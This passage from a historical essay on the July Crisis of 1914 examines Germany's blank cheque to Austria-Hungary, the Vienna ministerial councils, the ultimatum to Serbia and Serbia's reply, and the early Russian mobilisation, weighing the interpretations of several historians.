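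Above all, Russia had to stay out, and Berlin had several reasons for thinking it would, one of which was Russia's military weakness. Jagow told Lichnowsky that Russia was not ready to strike, but that within a few years it would have the men, the Baltic fleet and the strategic railways to crush Germany. The Russians knew this, he argued, and so wanted peace for the time being. He expected them to stay quieter the more firmly Austria-Hungary acted and the more strongly Germany supported it. Zimmermann added that Russia often bluffed, and that Russians liked to threaten with the sword but not to draw it for others.

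Jagow's argument had some merit, since a country whose army is growing has a reason to wait. But waiting could also mean abandoning Serbia, and Jagow did not ask how much that would matter to Russia. Nor did he consider that a show of German firmness might lead the Russians to arm instead of backing down. Russia's army was unfinished, but it could still put more men in the field than Germany. Riezler conceded in 1930 that Germany had taken a risk out of fear, and that it had possibly thought the risk smaller than it was because it underestimated Russia's willingness to fight.

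Berlin also believed that solidarity between monarchs would outweigh Russian sympathy for fellow Slavs, which Mulligan lists among its mistakes. German diplomats planned to tell the powers that every monarchy had an interest in clearing out what they called the Belgrade nest of anarchists. Russia could then excuse its inaction by saying that, like other civilised states, it did not approve of bombs and revolvers. Vienna similarly hoped, according to *The First World War*, that Russia would give Serbia no more than verbal support, provided that Austria-Hungary could prove beyond doubt that the Serbian government had taken part in the murder.

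That proof was missing. Riezler wrote on 11 July that the evidence had to be overwhelming and beyond question, but Franz Joseph had already admitted to Wilhelm that there would probably be none. The argument also depended on Serbia remaining independent. Schoen reported that Russia could well stay inactive as long as Austria-Hungary did not question Serbia's independence, but earlier in the report he had called the planned demands incompatible with Serbia's dignity as an independent state and said that Serbia obviously could not accept them.

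Finally, Berlin relied on France and Britain to calm Russia. Zimmermann assumed that neither wanted a war then, and Britain had a crisis in Ireland to deal with. Bethmann Hollweg hoped that France would plead for peace in St Petersburg, which would weaken its alliance with Russia. He had also seen Britain cooperate during the Balkan Wars and expected it to do so again.

German leaders wanted London and Paris to help with a plan partly meant to break up the Entente, which gave both governments a reason to refuse. They could lose Russia as an ally by failing to support it over Serbia, just as Germany feared losing Austria-Hungary. Bethmann Hollweg seems to have understood this only on 27 July, when Riezler recorded the chancellor's fear that France and Britain would commit themselves to Russia to avoid alienating it.

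Berlin had several reasons to think that Russia would stay out, which may have made the risk look smaller than it was. The reasons were not independent, because two of them, outrage over Sarajevo and the shock that was supposed to make France urge peace, would fade with every week that passed. On 14 July Riezler noted that Vienna would do better to act before the French president's visit to Russia, when France would be taken by surprise, but Vienna chose to wait until the visit was over.

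### Better now than later

Jagow wrote to Lichnowsky that he did not want a preventive war, one started now to avoid a worse one later, but that Germany must not shirk a fight if one came. This view was common in Berlin. The day before he first met Hoyos, Zimmermann received two General Staff studies, one on Russia's railways and one on its growing power. Bethmann Hollweg told Riezler that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. Zimmermann also thought that indignation over the murders made Austria-Hungary's Slav troops reliable for the moment, though Conrad had admitted that they might not be in a few years.

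Someone who believes that a general war is coming anyway, and will be harder to win in 1917, can regard causing one by accident in 1914 as less than a complete loss. The weakness of this argument is its assumption that war was inevitable. Jagow accepted that the Russian government wanted peace for now, and Bethmann Hollweg had reported progress in his talks with Britain as recently as April, so a few more years of peace might have brought a settlement as easily as a defeat.

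A month before the promise, Bethmann Hollweg did not favour a preventive war. Count Lerchenfeld, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, described a conversation with him in a letter of 4 June, which Dirr also printed. The chancellor agreed that the right moment for such a war had passed and said Germany's chances had been best in 1905. He said Wilhelm had never waged a preventive war and never would. He worried about feeding the population in a long war. Some conservatives hoped a war would cure Germany's domestic troubles, but he expected a world war to strengthen the Social Democrats and perhaps topple some thrones. When he spoke to Riezler in July, he still feared a general war but was now prepared to risk one.

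### What was the promise for?

Historians still disagree about the purpose of the promise, and there are three main readings of it. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, remarked that if scholars could not untangle the events of 1914 after a century, it was no surprise that leaders at the time failed to understand each other.

On the narrowest reading, Berlin wanted a local victory. Mulligan holds that the blank cheque was meant mainly to bring Germany and Austria-Hungary a political or military success in the Balkans, and that German leaders did not think a general war probable on 5 July. This reading explains Berlin's constant calls for speed, its decision not to mobilise and its feigned surprise. It also explains why Bethmann Hollweg protested to Wilhelm on 20 July about the crown prince's warlike telegrams, which he thought could upset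 the effort to keep the war local. It does not explain why Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg so readily promised support in a war with Russia, or why they took so little care to avoid one. Zimmermann's remark to Hoyos that war was 90 per cent likely also counts against this reading if he meant a European war, but a Bavarian diplomat reported on 9 July that Zimmermann was sure the war could be localised.

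Jarausch argues that Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk with three possible outcomes in mind. In his view, a local war would be a triumph and might split the Entente. A continental war against Russia and France was about equally likely and less desirable, but the General Staff promised a good chance of winning it. He considered only a world war, with Britain or another great power joining in, too dangerous to accept. Andreas Hillgruber had already linked the policy to Riezler's theory in 1966. In a book published shortly before the war, Riezler had argued that the great powers were now too afraid of mutual destruction to fight each other, and that a skilful government could exploit this fear by bluffing for limited gains. He had also warned that a government that bluffed too far might be unable to retreat.

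Unlike the local reading, the calculated-risk reading accounts for the fact that German leaders knew the danger and accepted it. Riezler's letter to his fiancée fits it almost word for word. But the reading relies heavily on Riezler, and Jarausch himself warns against treating the assistant's theories as the chancellor's policy. It may also make the policy look more carefully thought out than it was. A continental war was tolerable only if Britain stayed neutral, but according to Schoen, the prevailing view in Berlin was that Britain would join Germany's enemies because it could not let France sink to a second-rate power. If that view was right, a continental war without Britain was hardly possible, and the choice was between a local war and a world war. Erdmann put more weight on fatalism, noting that Bethmann Hollweg had thought as early as 1911 that the people needed a war. Afflerbach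 believes that bluff and fatalism both played a part.

The third reading treats the promise as a deliberate step towards a preventive war. Its best evidence is military. The war council of 1912 had put off a general war until the summer of 1914, and that spring Moltke told Jagow that Germany should wage a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance. Bethmann Hollweg later used the term "preventive war" to a politician, Konrad Haussmann. According to the Leo Baeck Institute, the historian John Röhl still defends Fischer's central claim that Germany incited the war. This reading would explain why Germany attached no conditions to its promise, since a government that wants a war has no reason to restrain an ally that may start it.

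The idea that Germany planned the war fits the events of early July less well. Wilhelm turned down Falkenhayn's offer to begin preparations, and Berlin left the decision to Vienna, which it suspected would do nothing. Both choices would be odd if Germany had been planning to start a war. The wish to keep the Galician troops unmobilised makes even less sense, because Germany's war plan relied on those troops to pin the Russians down. And the generals of 1912 could not have known that an assassination would provide an occasion for war just as the canal was ready.

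Jarausch describes the decision of 5 July as a loose compromise between men who wanted different things, and this is probably the best answer. Wilhelm expected Russia to back down and wanted Serbia punished. Moltke wanted the larger war, but he was not at Potsdam. Bethmann Hollweg hoped for a local success and was prepared to fight Russia and France if he did not get it. The result was therefore only partly entrapment, because Bethmann Hollweg had seen that Austria-Hungary could draw Germany into a war he did not want and had accepted that risk.

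## What did Austria-Hungary do with the promise?

On 7 July, the day after Bethmann Hollweg confirmed Germany's promise, Berchtold presented it to Austria-Hungary's other ministers as a reason to move against Serbia. All but one wanted to send Serbia demands that it would have to refuse. The government took sixteen more days to deliver the demands and declared war on 28 July, about two weeks before its army could attack. Most of the evidence suggests that its leaders wanted this war before they heard from Berlin, but would probably not have risked it without German support.

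### The council of 7 July

Austria-Hungary had no joint cabinet, so when a matter concerned both states, the common ministers for foreign affairs, war and finance met the prime ministers of Austria and Hungary. According to the minutes of their 7 July meeting, *Protokoll des zu Wien am 7. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, the official subject was the unrest in Bosnia, but Berchtold opened by saying that they should first decide whether the time had come to make Serbia harmless for good.

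Berchtold reported that the talks in Berlin had gone very well. Wilhelm II and Bethmann Hollweg had promised Germany's "unconditional support" in a war with Serbia. He admitted that such a war could bring in Russia, but argued that Russia was patiently building a league of Balkan states to use against the monarchy, so Austria-Hungary's position would get worse the longer it waited.

Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, accepted that war had come closer. But he said he would never agree to a surprise attack, and he regretted that Hoyos had discussed one in Berlin. He wanted to first send Serbia demands that were hard but possible to fulfil, and an ultimatum only if it did not meet them. If Serbia gave in, Austria-Hungary would have a striking diplomatic success. If it refused, he would support a war to make Serbia smaller, but not to destroy it, because Russia would fight to the death to prevent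 that.

He also objected to taking advice from Berlin, saying it was not Germany's business to judge whether Austria-Hungary should strike now. He did not accept that waiting would make things worse. He argued that Germany had just cleared the way for Bulgaria to join the alliance, which might force Romania back into line, and that France's low birth rate would in time leave Germany with more troops to face Russia. Berchtold replied that Russia's population growth far outweighed France's low birth rate.

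Karl Stürgkh, the Austrian prime minister, agreed with Tisza that Vienna had to decide for itself whether a war was necessary. But he thought it should give great weight to Germany's promise of unreserved loyalty and its advice to act immediately. Although Berlin had set no deadline for using the promise, he warned that if Austria-Hungary hesitated, it might not be so sure of German support later.

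The others needed little persuading. Leon Biliński, the common finance minister responsible for Bosnia, said he had never doubted German support, since Tschirschky had given him firm assurances in November 1912. He thought Serbs understood only force. Alexander Krobatin, the war minister, wanted to mobilise in secret and pointed out that the last two big wars had begun without a declaration.

Berchtold told the council that another diplomatic victory over Serbia was not worth having, because Serbia had backed down three times in recent years and the tension had grown each time. German leaders could see Austria-Hungary's ultimatum of October 1913 as proof that pressure on Serbia worked, but they had promised support to a government that no longer wanted that kind of success.

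The ministers agreed with Tisza that Austria-Hungary should present demands and then an ultimatum before any mobilisation. Everyone except Tisza also agreed that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless, even if it humiliated Serbia, and that the demands must go far enough to make a refusal foreseeable. Tisza conceded that the demands could be very hard, provided that nobody could clearly see that Austria-Hungary meant them to be unacceptable. Otherwise, he said, it would have no tenable legal basis for declaring war. He asked to see the note before it went out and hinted that he would resign if his colleagues ignored him. Berchtold remarked at the end that Tisza's procedure would in all probability lead to war too.

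In the afternoon Conrad answered questions about a war with Russia. He asked the ministers to keep his answers out of the minutes, but according to *The First World War*, he told them he could mobilise against Serbia first and Russia later, as long as the order for full mobilisation came by the fifth day of the deployment against Serbia. A long debate followed on the likely course of a European war. Rauchensteiner concludes that everyone present must have realised that such a war was highly probable. "Highly probable" may be too strong, since the details of the debate have not survived, but the ministers plainly knew they were deciding on more than a Balkan campaign.

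Hoyos took the minutes, and Berchtold made many corrections to the draft, so the record is not neutral. Berchtold struck out the list of possible demands, for example, and left only a remark that the ministers had discussed them. But Tisza also corrected the fair copy, and all the participants signed its cover sheet, so the account of Tisza's objections is probably close to what he said.

After the council, Baron Wladimir von Giesl, the envoy to Serbia, came to Berchtold for instructions before returning to Belgrade. Nobody had yet written the demands, but according to *The First World War*, Berchtold told him, "However the Serbs react, you must break off relations and leave the country."

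### How Tisza came round

Tisza put his case to Franz Joseph in a letter of 8 July, which Berchtold read aloud to the emperor the next day. Tisza asked for a public declaration that Austria-Hungary did not want to destroy or annex Serbia. He proposed that, if Austria-Hungary won, Serbia should give up its recent conquests to Bulgaria, Greece and Albania, and pay for the war. Austria-Hungary could use the debt to keep Serbia under control for a long time. Rauchensteiner points out that Hoyos had said much the same in Berlin, for which Tisza had rebuked him.

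On 10 July the German ambassador, Tschirschky, reported that Berchtold had complained about Tisza, who wanted to proceed in a "gentleman-like" manner. Berchtold thought this unsuitable for an opponent like Serbia. He was considering a 48-hour deadline and an Austro-Hungarian agency in Belgrade to watch the nationalists, and he said it would be "very disagreeable" to him if Serbia accepted everything. He was eager to know what Berlin thought of the demands.

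Berlin thus had an invitation to help shape the ultimatum almost two weeks before its delivery. In notes for his own officials, Wilhelm suggested a harsher demand. He wanted Serbia to withdraw from the sanjak, a strip of land between Serbia and Montenegro, and added that this would cause a row. Beside Tisza's plea for gentlemanly conduct, he wrote that it was nonsense to treat murderers that way.

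Tisza gave way on 14 July. Historians disagree about how much the German promise influenced him. *The First World War* follows earlier work by Norman Stone and F. R. Bridge in treating the Hoyos mission as a key factor in Tisza's gradual conversion. Williamson (1993), in *Confrontation with Serbia*, doubts that the argument about German support swayed Tisza and gives more weight to the fear that Romania, with Serbia's backing, might try to take Transylvania, a region of Hungary with many Romanian inhabitants. István Burián, who represented Hungary at the court in Vienna, also argued strongly for a military solution.

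These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Tisza had told the council on 7 July that Austria-Hungary would have to keep a considerable force in Transylvania to deter Romania. It could do so only if another power took on much of the Russian army. German support therefore mattered to him even if the argument that finally won him over was about Romania.

In return, Tisza got an assurance that Austria-Hungary would not take Balkan land for itself. On 7 July he had said that, as Hungarian prime minister, he could never let the monarchy annex part of Serbia. The modern editor of the minutes explains that Tisza worried that bringing more Slavs into the empire would weaken the Hungarians' dominant position.

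Tisza made the council of 19 July adopt this assurance as a unanimous resolution. *Protokoll des zu Wien am 19. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates* records how his colleagues weakened it. Berchtold accepted it only with reservations, because conditions in the Balkans might change by the end of the war. Stürgkh pointed out that Austria-Hungary could still make Serbia dependent by removing its dynasty and imposing a military agreement. Krobatin wanted a permanent bridgehead across the river Sava.

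In the end they resolved to tell the powers, as soon as the war began, that Austria-Hungary was not fighting for conquest and would not absorb Serbia. But the resolution allowed "strategically necessary" changes to the border, temporary occupations, and the transfer of Serbian land to other states. Conrad recalled in his memoirs that governments had given similar pledges in the Balkan Wars and that nobody had cared about them afterwards.

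The resolution mattered to Germany because its government thought that a war over territory would be hard to keep local. Tisza had seen the same danger and told the council that an early promise to annex nothing would be one of the monarchy's strongest diplomatic advantages. But Serbia would hardly have been independent after losing much of its land to its neighbours and its freedom of action to Vienna, and Russia was unlikely to care which states had taken the land.

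### Why Vienna waited

By 7 July most of the government was ready to act, but Giesl delivered the ultimatum only on 23 July. Tisza's resistance explains at most one week of that delay. Williamson also plays down the official inquiry into the murders. Friedrich von Wiesner, a lawyer at the foreign ministry, left for Sarajevo on 10 July and reported on 13 July. He established that the assassins got their weapons in Serbia with help from Serbian officials, but he found no proof that the Serbian government was involved. Vienna did not wait for better evidence, and it failed to use much of the information it already had on the Black Hand.

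Harvest leave was a harder obstacle to overcome. Conrad, who most wanted an immediate attack, had himself introduced the practice early in his career as chief of the General Staff, letting soldiers go home in midsummer to help with the harvest. Williamson found in the military archives that on 6 July Conrad's staff told him that large parts of the units at Zagreb, Cracow, Budapest, Graz and several other places were away. The last of them would be back by 25 July. Conrad cancelled future leave but did not recall the men already away. A recall would have disrupted the harvest, the railways and perhaps the mobilisation plans, and it would have revealed Vienna's intentions to every government in Europe.

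Raymond Poincaré, the French president, was also due to be in St Petersburg until 23 July, and Berchtold did not want the French and Russian leaders to be together when they heard of the ultimatum. Williamson reckons the visit added at least two days to the delay. Harvest leave may also explain why Berchtold took his time with Tisza, since he knew nothing could happen before about 21 July.

Berlin had hoped that shock at the murders would keep the other powers quiet, and at first there was some basis for this hope. On 1 July the Serbian minister in London telegraphed that nearly all the English newspapers blamed Serbian revolutionaries for the murders (*The Serbian Blue Book*, 1914). Rauchensteiner writes in his chapter *Bloody Sundays* that the European states would have fully understood immediate action against Serbia. By late July this sympathy had faded.

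The delay also allowed the secret to leak. German diplomats in Rome let slip Vienna's intentions, and the Italians passed them on. Williamson thinks the Russians almost certainly warned Serbia, though he has to infer this because many telegrams between Belgrade and St Petersburg from these weeks are missing. On 18 July Nikola Pašić, the Serbian prime minister, told his legations that Serbia would accept no infringement of its sovereignty. A Serbian dispatch from shortly before the ultimatum, reprinted by the World War I Document Archive, described military preparations near the frontier and reported that people in Austria-Hungary expected to finish a war before Europe could intervene.

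Vienna meanwhile tried to look harmless. Conrad and Krobatin went on holiday, and Berchtold told Tschirschky that this was deliberate. When the ultimatum came, the Entente could use the earlier reassurances as evidence that Austria-Hungary could not be trusted.

In *The First World War*, Rauchensteiner doubts that time was decisive and warns against judging 1914 by the standards of 1939. His doubt is reasonable, because Austria-Hungary could not have carried out the lightning campaign that Berlin had in mind even if it had acted promptly. In late July its army needed more than two weeks from the order to mobilise until it could attack. At that pace, an ultimatum on 8 July would have led to an invasion towards the end of the month, leaving the other powers ample time to respond. The delay still lost Germany sympathy and the advantage of surprise.

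### The ultimatum

The ministers settled the text of the ultimatum before the council of 19 July formally opened. Berchtold proposed delivering it on Thursday 23 July, so that the deadline would expire on Saturday and mobilisation orders could go out overnight. He opposed any further delay because Berlin was getting nervous.

Giesl handed over the note at six in the evening. Pašić was away campaigning for an election, so the finance minister, Lazar Paču, received it. In the note, Austria-Hungary accused Serbia of tolerating a movement to detach territory from the monarchy. It required the Serbian government to print a condemnation of this movement on the front page of its official gazette, and the king to communicate it to the army in an order of the day. Ten demands followed, and Serbia had 48 hours to accept them all.

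| Demand | Serbia's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Suppress publications that incite hatred of Austria-Hungary | Promises a stricter press law and a change to the constitution |
| 2. Dissolve Narodna Odbrana, a nationalist society, and similar groups | Agrees, but says it has no proof against them |
| 3. Remove anti-Austrian teachers and teaching material | Agrees, once Vienna supplies evidence |
| 4. Dismiss officers and officials guilty of propaganda, whom Vienna will name | Agrees if a judicial inquiry proves their guilt |
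| 5. Let Austro-Hungarian representatives help suppress the movement inside Serbia | Finds the demand unclear; accepts cooperation only within international law and criminal procedure |
| 6. Open a judicial inquiry into the plot, with Austro-Hungarian delegates taking part | Will hold an inquiry, but refuses to admit the delegates |
| 7. Arrest Vojislav Tankosić and Milan Ciganović, two suspected accomplices | Has arrested Tankosić; cannot find Ciganović |
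| 8. Stop arms smuggling and punish the border officials who helped the assassins | Agrees |
| 9. Explain hostile remarks by senior officials | Agrees, once Vienna identifies the remarks and proves them |
| 10. Report on all these measures without delay | Agrees |

The fifth and sixth demands mattered most because they would have brought Austro-Hungarian officials into Serbia to do the work of its police and courts. The other demands were humiliating, but Serbia could carry them out itself. Once the officials were there, Vienna could have complained of obstruction at any time. An honest inquiry would also have endangered the Serbian state, since the trail led to Dimitrijević, its chief of military intelligence. On 24 July, according to *The July Crisis*, Russian ministers discussed the demands as "wholly unacceptable" to Serbia as a sovereign state.

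There is a case for the two clauses. The introduction to the *Austro-Hungarian Red Book*, a government collection of documents defending Vienna's policy, describes a long underground campaign to break up the monarchy. Men in Serbian service had armed the killers, and Vienna had little reason to trust an inquiry run by their colleagues. But if Vienna had mainly wanted a credible inquiry, it could have negotiated over who would take part and under whose authority. Berchtold had already told Giesl to leave Belgrade whatever the Serbs replied.

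### The reply and the declaration of war

Pašić delivered Serbia's answer in person at a quarter to six on Saturday 25 July. In a circular to Serbia's legations, reprinted by the World War I Document Archive, he wrote that the government had gone as far as it could. Giesl said he would have to compare the reply with his instructions. By the time Pašić got back to his ministry, a note from Giesl had arrived, rejecting the reply and announcing that he was leaving that evening.

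Serbia's reply was more evasive than it looks in a table. Several of its concessions depended on evidence that Vienna had yet to provide, and on the sixth demand it refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the inquiry into the assassination. Williamson judges that the reply seemed to concede much but yielded almost nothing on the crucial points. Baron Musulin, who had drafted the ultimatum, admired it as a brilliant piece of diplomacy. But Serbia also offered to submit any remaining dispute to the international tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers. A government that wanted its demands met could easily have tested this offer. Vienna did not want to, because a compromise would have brought the kind of diplomatic success that its ministers had called worthless on 7 July.

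Austria-Hungary could still choose whether to go to war after it broke off relations with Serbia on 25 July, and Germany still had time to influence that choice. On 23 July Berchtold had corrected Giesl for calling the note an ultimatum, since only a declaration of war or a Serbian attack would start hostilities.

Conrad would not be ready to attack until about 12 August and saw no hurry to declare war before then. Berchtold disagreed, because waiting would give the other powers two more weeks to mediate. He obtained Franz Joseph's consent, and Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. The declaration gave the army no advantage. It was useful to Berchtold mainly because it made a settlement based on the Serbian reply much harder.

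### When did Berlin see the text?

Berchtold gave Tschirschky a copy of the ultimatum late on 21 July, and it reached Berlin the next day, about 24 hours before Giesl delivered it. The Germans had apparently expected to see it much earlier. According to Williamson, Berchtold had been telling them less since he discovered the leak in Rome, and the draft was virtually settled by the time they saw it.

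German officials had known the gist of the demands for some time, so the late notice is a weak excuse, though it let them say that they had no part in the wording. Tschirschky had reported on 10 July that Vienna might make impossible demands, and Schoen's report to Munich shows that by 18 July the Foreign Office did not expect Serbia to accept them. On 21 and 22 July, when the text was still on its way or had only just arrived, Bethmann Hollweg was defending the demands as fair and moderate.

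Berlin still had a day to ask Vienna by telegram to postpone the note, extend the deadline or drop the sixth demand. After Serbia replied on 25 July, Berlin could have made further support depend on Vienna's accepting the reply as a basis for talks. The treaty of 1879 did not prevent this. But Berlin had spent two weeks complaining that Vienna was too slow. Asking for a pause would have meant reversing that advice and risking the quarrel with its ally that it had made the promise to avoid.

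### Did Berlin push Vienna?

The older view is that Germany pushed Austria-Hungary to act. Luigi Albertini, an Italian journalist who wrote a three-volume history of the war's origins, argued this repeatedly, as did Fritz Fischer, and John Röhl restated the case in 2008 in his biography of Wilhelm II. In Fischer's version, as Williamson summarises it, Franz Joseph and Berchtold reacted slowly to the murders and acted only because of constant German pressure, with barely veiled threats of desertion.

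Plenty of evidence suggests that Germany pressed Austria-Hungary to act. Wilhelm wrote "Now or never!" before Vienna had asked him for anything, and by 4 July Tschirschky had stopped advising caution and was calling for immediate action. Szögyény passed on German impatience throughout July, and on 25 July he telegraphed that Berlin urgently advised Vienna to begin military operations at once and present the world with a fait accompli. Stürgkh's speech on 7 July also shows that German advice carried weight in the council. If German support might fade, Vienna also took a risk by not using it.

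Williamson, Rauchensteiner and the British historian John Leslie argue that Vienna took the initiative. By 4 July, Williamson notes, every senior policymaker except Tisza was prepared to consider war. Franz Joseph had told Tschirschky on 2 July that the situation with Serbia was intolerable. In this account, Vienna already favoured war without German prompting and asked for German support to cover that policy. Williamson thinks historians have misread German calls for speed as coercion, when they mostly reflect bewilderment that Vienna was letting a favourable moment pass.

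Berchtold also had a personal motive, according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*. He had hoped until June to reach an agreement with Serbia, felt humiliated when this failed, and did not want to look weak again.

In December 1918, Leopold von Andrian-Werburg, an Austro-Hungarian diplomat who had taken part in the discussions at the foreign ministry, wrote, "We began the war, not the Germans." Wank (1993), in *Desperate Counsel in Vienna in July 1914*, calls this a much more direct confession than a similar one by Hoyos. Leslie had published Andrian's account a few years earlier. It deserves some weight, because an Austrian official had good reason to blame Germany after the defeat. But Andrian belonged to the small circle that had wanted war, and he may have exaggerated his own influence.

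Vienna's conduct after 7 July also makes it hard to believe that Berlin was in command. The Germans wanted speed, but Vienna took more than two weeks to deliver its ultimatum. Berchtold refused German requests to offer Italy something to keep it in the alliance. Berlin also expected to see the ultimatum well in advance, but got it only the day before it was delivered. Germany did not withdraw its promise over any of this.

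None of this shows that Vienna would have gone ahead alone. It had sought Germany's answer before deciding, and its ministers knew that they might have to fight Russia. Conrad's memoirs describe an audience on 5 July, before the German reply arrived, at which he asked Franz Joseph whether they would go to war with Serbia if Germany stood by them. The emperor said that in that case they would. Conrad was not an impartial witness, but his account fits what everyone else did that week. It also fits what happened during the First Balkan War, when Germany withdrew its support and Austria-Hungary did not attack.

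The two camps are partly answering different questions. Williamson and the others are probably right that the wish for war came from Vienna, while Fischer and Röhl are right that German backing made it possible to act on it. A refusal from Berlin would very likely have stopped the attack, or at least reduced it to another diplomatic confrontation. Even a conditional promise might have been enough. Tisza's colleagues used the promise against him on 7 July, but if Germany had offered support only for demands that Serbia could meet, he could have used it to defend his own policy.

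## Why did the war spread, and why could Germany not take the promise back?

Germany's policy of localising the conflict failed within three days of the ultimatum. From 24 July German ambassadors asked the other great powers to leave Austria-Hungary and Serbia to themselves, and by 26 July Russia, France and Britain had all refused. Germany kept to the policy until the night of 29 July, when Bethmann Hollweg learned that Britain would probably fight. He then tried to hold Vienna back, but he never told Berchtold that Germany would stay out of a war if Vienna ignored him. Meanwhile, Moltke was urging Vienna to mobilise.

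### Asking Europe to stand aside

On 24 July the German ambassador in Paris read the French government a statement that Austria-Hungary and Serbia should settle the matter between them. A French official asked whether war would follow if Serbia did not give in completely, and the ambassador said he had no instructions. The exchange appears in *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), a collection of telegrams that the Russian government published to justify its policy. The next day the German ambassador in St Petersburg, Count Pourtalès, handed over a note in which Germany made the same request and falsely claimed that it had not known the text of the ultimatum before its delivery.

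Germany wanted France and Britain to calm Russia. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, answered that this was quite impossible. He expected Austro-Hungarian mobilisation to lead to Russian mobilisation, after which the interests of every power would be at stake. On 26 July the German ambassador in Paris tried again, saying that avoiding war now depended on Russia and that he hoped France would use its influence there. The acting French foreign minister replied that Germany might do the same in Vienna, especially since Serbia had been so conciliatory. The ambassador said this was not possible because Germany had decided not to intervene between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. The minister then rejected the German proposal.

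Bethmann Hollweg had given up any say over Serbia on 6 July, so his ambassador had nothing to offer when he asked France to restrain Russia. The ambassador also explained that Germany would not restrain Austria-Hungary.

Karl Kautsky, a socialist who edited the German Foreign Office's papers after the revolution of 1918, thought that the very request to localise the conflict made war likely. *The Guilt of William Hohenzollern* argues that localisation forced Russia either to give up its position in the Balkans without a fight or to declare war on Austria-Hungary. A joint settlement by the powers would have offered a way out, but it would also have denied Vienna a free hand. Kautsky was writing a polemic, and his view of localisation as a fraud is hard to accept given the Bavarian report of 18 July. But his point about Russia's choice holds even if Berlin was sincere.

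### Why Russia would not treat it as Austria's affair

Serbia asked Russia for help at once. On 24 July its prince regent telegraphed Tsar Nicholas II that Serbia could not defend itself. He offered to accept every condition compatible with Serbia's independence, and any others the tsar advised him to accept. Russia could therefore have pressed Serbia to submit, as it had in 1909 and 1913. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, looked for a compromise. On 26 July he proposed to the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that they rewrite parts of the ultimatum together, and he thought most of the demands were negotiable if the evidence was sound. But on the same day he instructed his ambassador in Rome to say that Russia "cannot possibly avoid coming to the help of Servia".

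Russian ministers cared about more than Serbia. Sazonov told London that an Austro-Hungarian triumph would upset the European balance of power. If Serbia became a dependency of Vienna, Romania and Bulgaria would have good reason to align with Vienna too. At the council of 24 July, ministers also argued that Russia's earlier concessions had only encouraged Germany to ask for more.

Wilhelm II's private notes show that the Russians understood the stakes. When Berchtold assured Russia that he did not want to change the balance of power in the Balkans, Wilhelm wrote on the report that the balance had to change. He added that Austria-Hungary must dominate the smaller Balkan states at Russia's expense.

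### Russia mobilises

Russia moved towards war in stages, and until 30 July the tsar could still have stopped short of full mobilisation.

| Date (1914) | Russian measure |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Ministers agree to ask Vienna for a longer deadline and, in principle, to mobilise four military districts against Austria-Hungary if necessary |
| 26 July | The "period preparatory to war" begins across European Russia: troops return to barracks, officers come back from leave and border fortresses prepare |
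| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia; Sazonov announces partial mobilisation for the next day |
| 29 July | Nicholas II approves general mobilisation, then cancels it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm; partial mobilisation goes ahead |
| 30 July | Sazonov and the generals persuade him to order general mobilisation after all |

*The First World War* puts Russia's partial mobilisation at thirteen army corps, plus the Baltic and Black Sea fleets. Sazonov blamed the Austro-Hungarians, who had mobilised eight corps, about half their army.

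Russia meant partial mobilisation as a warning to Vienna alone, but its army had no workable plan for it. The generals warned that calling up only some districts would disrupt the railways if they later had to call up the rest, leaving Russia half prepared to face Germany. Sazonov came to agree once he concluded that Germany was backing Vienna's refusal to negotiate.

Germany's own messages made matters worse. On 27 July Jagow told foreign diplomats that Germany would not mobilise if Russia mobilised only against Austria-Hungary. On 29 July Pourtalès warned Sazonov that further Russian preparations would force Germany to mobilise. The tsar asked Wilhelm to explain the contradiction between this warning and the friendly telegrams Wilhelm was sending him, and suggested referring the Austro-Serbian dispute to the tribunal at The Hague. Bethmann Hollweg told Pourtalès that The Hague was out of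 the question.

How much blame Russia deserves for its general mobilisation is still disputed. It was the first by any great power and came while Bethmann Hollweg was at last pressing Vienna to negotiate. The Russian order went out the evening before the Austro-Hungarian one, although the French ambassador in St Petersburg reported that Russia was responding to a general mobilisation in Austria-Hungary. In Russia's defence, its army could mobilise and then wait on the frontier, so the order did not have to mean war. The German military representative at the tsar's court telegraphed on 30 July that the Russians had mobilised out of anxiety and "without aggressive intentions".

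In *The Origins of the World War*, Fay concluded that none of the powers wanted a European war. This fits Nicholas and Sazonov reasonably well, though it is too generous to Moltke. Berlin had hoped to keep Russia from acting by having Vienna leave its northern corps unmobilised. Vienna mostly did so at first, but Russia mobilised anyway.

### The Kaiser reads Serbia's reply

On 25 July Wilhelm was still delighted with the ultimatum and wrote on a telegram from Belgrade that one should stamp on the Serbian rabble. Three days later he decided there was no longer any reason for war.

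Serbia's reply reached the German Foreign Office on 27 July. According to Bülow, the long French text was hard to read, and officials lost a good deal of time having it copied. Wilhelm, who had just returned from his cruise, saw it on the morning of 28 July. He called it a brilliant achievement for a deadline of only 48 hours and a great moral success for Vienna. He noted that Giesl might as well have stayed in Belgrade, and that he himself would never have ordered mobilisation in response to such a reply.

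Wilhelm then wrote to his government proposing that it congratulate Vienna and say that war was no longer necessary. Because he did not trust the Serbs to keep their word, he proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade until they had carried out their promises. He was also thinking of the Austro-Hungarian army, which had mobilised twice in recent years without fighting. He thought a third time would cause bad feeling towards the dynasty unless the troops could at least set foot on foreign soil. He was willing to mediate on this basis.

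Wilhelm's letter came too late to prevent the declaration of war. According to Rauchensteiner, Berchtold had submitted the declaration to Franz Joseph on 26 July. Vienna telegraphed it to Serbia through Romania on the 28th because it had no envoy left in Belgrade. Wilhelm may have read Serbia's reply late because the text was being copied, but Bethmann Hollweg had a separate warning. Tschirschky telegraphed on the afternoon of 27 July that Vienna would declare war the next day or the day after, and the chancellor did not ask Vienna to wait.

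Bethmann Hollweg passed on Wilhelm's proposal only on the evening of 28 July, and changed it considerably. He suggested occupying Belgrade and agreed that Serbia had gone a long way to meet the demands, but he left out Wilhelm's conclusion that the reason for war had gone. Instead, he dwelt on Germany's awkward position, arguing that until Vienna was ready to attack, Berlin would have to fend off other governments' proposals and take the blame for a world war. He insisted that Russia must bear the responsibility if the conflict spread.

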